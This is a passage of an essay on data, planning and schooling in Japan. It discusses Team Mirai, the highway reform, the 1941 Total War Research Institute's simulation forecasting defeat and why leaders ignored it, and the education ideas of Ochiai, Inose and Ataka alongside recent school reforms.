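Even so, Anno's Team Mirai gathers information about what people want, which a government needs as well as the kind of facts about debts and traffic that Inose's committee collected. The LDP has agreed to start using Team Mirai's tools for explaining bills and tracking political money, which anyone can copy for free.

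### Who chooses the aim, and who answers for mistakes?

Data cannot settle what a government should aim for. The University of Tokyo's *Kagaku-Gijutsu to Seiji* (2018), which introduces a textbook, says that regulating risk and promoting innovation both involve people's interests and values. The Canon Institute for Global Studies (2019) expected rival political groups to use AI against each other, and concluded that "what matters most is who uses AI and for what objectives".

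The highway dispute was partly of this kind. A mountain road that will never cover its costs may still get people to hospital, and a government can't learn from a traffic forecast how much that is worth. Koizumi's side was also unsure what it wanted. In an earlier assessment, Genron NPO blamed much of the confusion on a failure to decide whether privatisation was the goal or only a way to stop new roads.

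Team Mirai had to make a choice of this sort in 2026, when the major parties promised to cut the sales tax. Anno's party read dozens of suggestions from the public and proposed keeping the tax unchanged, with a tax credit for children and lower social insurance premiums. Anno described this as giving up some immediate relief to protect future services. Software could sort the suggestions, but the party had to decide how to weigh the interests of shoppers that year against those of future patients and pensioners.

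Accountability is another difficulty. In 2023 it emerged that the national identity system had linked some people to strangers' bank accounts, often because one resident had failed to log out of a shared terminal before the next person used it. The resident, the town office and the system's designers had all contributed to the error. The digital minister, Taro Kono, gave up three months of his ministerial pay, although he had not linked any of the accounts himself.

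Inose gave the best reply from either man in the 2002 speech, not in the dialogue. He argued that sharing accurate, objective information helps to settle disputes over reform. This is a good partial answer on aims, because once both sides accept that a road will lose money, its supporters have to argue openly that it is worth the loss, and voters can judge that argument. But it doesn't settle who should pay if the judgement is wrong. The committee's opinion addressed this by holding that whoever decides to build a road should carry the debt for it. Inose voted for that rule in 2002 and accepted a scheme without it a year later.

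## How does one get from data to a national plan, and what schooling does that take?

Inose's highway committee could tell from traffic counts and company accounts that Japan was building roads it didn't need, but its members had to work out for themselves who should own the roads and who should carry the debt. This takes *kosoryoku*, the ability to form a plan, which Ochiai and Inose trace to history and general learning (*kyoyo*).

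A town deciding whether to keep a bus that carries nine people a day needs more than figures. Someone has to choose what to count, because a council that counts passengers will cut the bus, while one that counts missed hospital appointments may keep it. Someone has to know why the bus runs, perhaps because a railway company promised it when it closed the local line. And someone has to think of a replacement, such as a shared taxi, for which the town has no figures because it has never run one. History helps with this too, because someone who has studied it may know what other places did when their buses stopped.

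### The students who forecast defeat

Inose's best example of data and planning is in *Showa 16-nen Natsu no Haisen* ("defeat in the summer of 1941", 1983). It is about the Total War Research Institute, which the government opened in the autumn of 1940. According to a military history, *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political …*, the institute produced studies but did not advise the government. Its first class of about 35 people, averaging 33 years old, arrived in April 1941. Most were civil servants, and the rest were military officers and employees of private companies.

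In July the staff turned the class into an imaginary cabinet. Each student took a ministry or agency close to his real job. Tadashi Sasaki, a Bank of Japan official, played the bank's governor, a job he actually got in 1969. The staff played the military high command and supplied the events, and the students responded with policies, using what they knew of their own ministries' figures.

*Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1* collects their reports and uses letters for countries, evidently N for Japan, A for the United States, D for the Soviet Union and X for Germany. The student finance minister dated his papers, which show how fast the exercise moved. He dealt with the imaginary October on 13 and 14 August and with December on 18 August.

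In the exercise, Germany and the United States went to war that October, and the Americans detained Japanese ships. The student cabinet decided to seize the Dutch East Indies and invaded in November. The army minister then urged a sudden attack on the United States. The prime minister argued for caution and the cabinet sided with him, but it gave way when it met the high command. At home, the students had to deal with runs on banks, a coal shortage and a cut in the daily rice ration from 2.3 to 1.9 *go* (less than 300 grams). An air raid on Tokyo in January 1942 burned down 32,000 houses.

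Shipping decided the result. In Inose's account, the students expected the enemy to sink about 1.2 million tons of merchant ships a year. Japanese yards could build only about 600,000, so the fleet would shrink by about 600,000 tons a year. Government planners thought the civilian economy needed 3 million tons of shipping, and three years of such losses would remove 1.8 million. Japan could therefore capture the oilfields of the Indies and still run out of oil, because it would not have the ships to bring the oil home.

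In late August the students told Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his ministers that Japan would win the early battles but could not sustain a long war. They concluded that the Soviet Union would eventually join in and Japan would lose. Inose writes that the army minister, Hideki Tojo, called this a mere exercise on paper. Tojo told them that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either, and that wars depend on things nobody has planned for.

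### Why the forecast changed nothing

On 12 October, Konoe and four ministers met at his home to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of war, according to an account held by JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records. His government resigned four days later because it could not agree on the negotiations with Washington (Sugaya, 2021, *大東亜戦争期における東條英機と徳富蘇峰*), and Tojo replaced him.

Officials then presented an oil forecast of their own to a conference before the emperor on 5 November. Japan had 8.4 million kilolitres in store and expected to use about 5 million a year. The planners assumed the Indies would supply 300,000 kilolitres in the first year of war, 2 million in the second and 4.5 million in the third. At the lowest point, they expected to have 150,000 kilolitres beyond a minimum reserve, or about eleven days' use. Teiichi Suzuki, the minister who presented the figures, told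 Inose some forty years later that the war had practically been decided and the numbers had to fit that decision.

Inose's story supports half of the claim about data. A few dozen well-informed people with ordinary statistics can make a useful forecast in about six weeks, but nobody with power has to act on it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Japanese Policy and Strategy Mid-War* (1959) explains that the cabinet and the armed services had separate lines of authority, and only the emperor was above both. The army or navy could also bring down a government by withdrawing its minister. The students had faced the same difficulty towards the end of their exercise, when the high command wanted to attack the Soviet Union as well. The student planners doubted that Japan could supply a second war, but a joint conference chose it anyway.

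According to Fujitsu Journal, Ochiai said in his 2018 talk that his joint projects with companies had never worked when the partner's representative was young, however able and energetic. He looked for people between their late thirties and mid-forties, who could make a decision and get colleagues to follow it. By that standard, the students of 1941 were slightly too young, and they had no authority.

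### The trouble with a forecast that came true

Inose published his book in 1983, when everyone knew how the war had ended. A writer who looks back for a correct forecast will usually find one, and it will seem wiser than it did at the time. The exercise also included a great naval victory over the American fleet, which the imaginary government celebrated for three days, and overwhelming German success against the Soviet Union. In fact, Japan lost the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and Germany lost at Stalingrad that winter. The staff may have included these events to test the students, so they are not quite failed predictions, but they would not fit easily into a story about foresight.

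The students' shipping forecast was also less accurate than their verdict. The Allies sank about a million tons in 1942, close to the students' figure, but more than 3.5 million in 1944. Japanese yards built about 1.7 million tons in 1944, nearly three times what the students had thought possible. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) describes how Japan adapted to the blockade by speeding up shipbuilding and replacing imports with domestic materials. The students underestimated both shipping losses and construction, but their verdict was still right because the first error was much larger.

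They were not the only ones to see the danger. The army had set up its own research unit after Soviet forces defeated it at Nomonhan in 1939. Kuniaki Makino, an economic historian, explains in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論* that the unit recruited economists of rival schools to measure the war economies of Japan, its allies and its likely enemies. Hiromi Arisawa, one of the leading members, had time for the work because he had been suspended from his university after the police arrested him and other left-wing professors. Wada notes in *Japanese Perspective of Total War* that the officers in charge of army and navy operations also predicted a long total war. In late October, the government and high command concluded in *Appendix No 2* to their policy study that the war in Europe would probably last a long time. Moriyama, in *Japan’s Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, is therefore wary of the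 popular idea that the Japanese are simply bad at handling information.

If so many people knew the odds, better data would probably not have prevented the war. In a book published a few months before the dialogue, Makino's explanation was that Japan's leaders saw certain decline if they stayed at peace under the American oil embargo, and a small chance of a good result if they went to war. People often gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. On this view, Japan lacked a believable plan for getting through the next few years without fighting. This makes the 1941 case a better argument for *kosoryoku* than for forecasting, though Inose usually tells it as a story about ignored facts.

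The 1941 case gives less support to the claim that plans come from historical understanding, because Tojo had used history too. The historian Matsumoto shows in *「決戦」と「講和」* that the leaders who started the war expected it to end as the war with Russia had in 1905, with a decisive battle and then a negotiated peace. But in 1905 Russia was in the middle of a revolution, and the American president mediated. In 1941 the United States was the enemy, and no neutral power was strong enough to mediate. So planners need to know why an earlier case turned out as it did, which is harder than knowing the outcome.

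It is unknown whether Inose brought up the 1941 exercise with Ochiai, though it fits the fourth chapter so well that he probably did.

### What Ochiai and Inose would teach

Besides his argument that uniform schooling suited only a growing population, Ochiai gave his Fujitsu audience two reasons for wanting variety. Families once watched the same few television channels, but each person now carries a device and finds different information on it. People also develop different difficulties with sight, hearing or movement as they age. He mentioned Ontenna, a Fujitsu device he had helped with, which deaf people clip to their hair to feel sounds.

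He also wanted more variety within each person's life. He suggested that young employees should spend about half their time playing, because new business ideas often come when people are not working.

The talk contained no syllabus, but Ochiai's textbook on lifelong learning builds education around language, physics, mathematics and art. Earlier, in *Nihon Saiko Senryaku*, he called for ending the national university entrance test and advised people in business to study art rather than take an MBA. His own laboratory is perhaps the best guide to what he has in mind. About 45 students work there on research projects, some with companies, and try to put the results to use.

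Inose contributes history and language. Judging by the title of his 2010 essay, *世界史の中の日本の将来* ("Japan's future within world history"), he would start from world history. That year, as vice-governor of Tokyo, he led a project to revive what he called the power of words. It trained city officials to argue clearly and promoted contests in which students recommend books to an audience. Inose, who has written biographies of novelists, regards the ability to describe a situation exactly as part of governing.

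Kazuto Ataka (2021), a data scientist at Keio University and strategy chief at Yahoo Japan, developed a similar idea more fully in slides for a government education council. His formula for the future is "dream × technology × design", so in his view a plan needs someone who can picture a world they want and someone who can build it. He listed four parts of a modern general education: the native language, a world language, problem-solving, and data and AI. He thought science students were typically weak in languages and humanities students in data.

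Ataka was harsher than Ochiai about schools, which he accused of training children as machines through writing drills, arithmetic sheets and excessive rules. In an international test in 2015, Japanese 14-year-olds scored near the top in mathematics, but very few said they liked it. More than half of pupils stop studying mathematics and science in the second year of high school, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to run a country on data.

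### What Japan has changed since 2018

In December 2019 the government began paying for a laptop or tablet for every pupil in primary and junior high school, under a programme called GIGA School. It had planned to finish in 2023, but sped up the work when the pandemic closed schools, and nearly every town had its devices by the spring of 2021. A teacher can use them to give each of 35 pupils a different exercise, as Ochiai would like, or to show the whole class the same worksheet. In the education ministry's sample tests, average scores in primary-school Japanese and arithmetic and in junior-high English fell between 2021 and 2024. The disruption of the pandemic and the time children spend on phones and games may explain the decline better than the school devices do.

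Data science has spread further. In 2019 the government set a target for all university students, about half a million a year, to learn the basics of data science and AI by 2025. High schools have had to teach a course in programming and data since 2022, and in January 2025 the subject entered the common university entrance test. Ochiai had wanted to abolish that kind of test, but the government used it to make sure that schools took data seriously.

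Schools have been slower with AI itself. The education ministry issued provisional guidance in 2023 and revised it in December 2024, allowing teachers and pupils to use generative AI but advising particular care with younger children. In the OECD's international survey of teachers, published in October 2025, about 17% of Japanese junior-high teachers said they had used AI in their work in the past year, compared with an average of 36%. In September 2025 a ministry council proposed more teaching about information technology for the next national curriculum, due around 2030. The proposal would also let schools move hours from one subject to another, a small step away from uniform schooling.

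### The case for common lessons

Uniform schooling has served Japan well. In the OECD's 2022 PISA tests, Japanese 15-year-olds came first among member countries in mathematics and science and second in reading. Ataka's slides include economists' estimates of how 13 changes would affect annual growth. Raising school attainment to the world's top level would add the most, at 0.6 percentage points a year, while the drop in population density as the population shrinks would reduce growth by only 0.1 points. Japan is already close to the top, so it can't expect much of that gain, but it could lose a lot if it let standards slip.

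Ochiai's link between uniform lessons and a growing population is also doubtful. A child in a shrinking village may well have to move to Osaka at 18, and will then need to know what children there were taught. When there are fewer children, each one who fails is also a greater loss to Japan. If schools become more varied, parents with money and education will probably find the good ones first.

Ataka found a large waste of talent that giving all children the same lessons has not prevented. Women are about half of the undergraduates at Princeton but only about a fifth at the University of Tokyo. He also found that a doctoral student at Yale paid nothing, because the university covered fees and living costs, while one at Tokyo without a special grant needed about 3.4 million yen a year. The government could deal with both problems without giving ten-year-olds different lessons. Ataka wanted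 the same basic grounding for everyone, followed by specialist training for some and generous support for a few.

That order also suits Inose's theory of reform, which depends on the public sharing accurate data. Voters can't use a forecast of traffic or oil unless they can read it, so at least the part of the syllabus that teaches this has to be the same for everyone.
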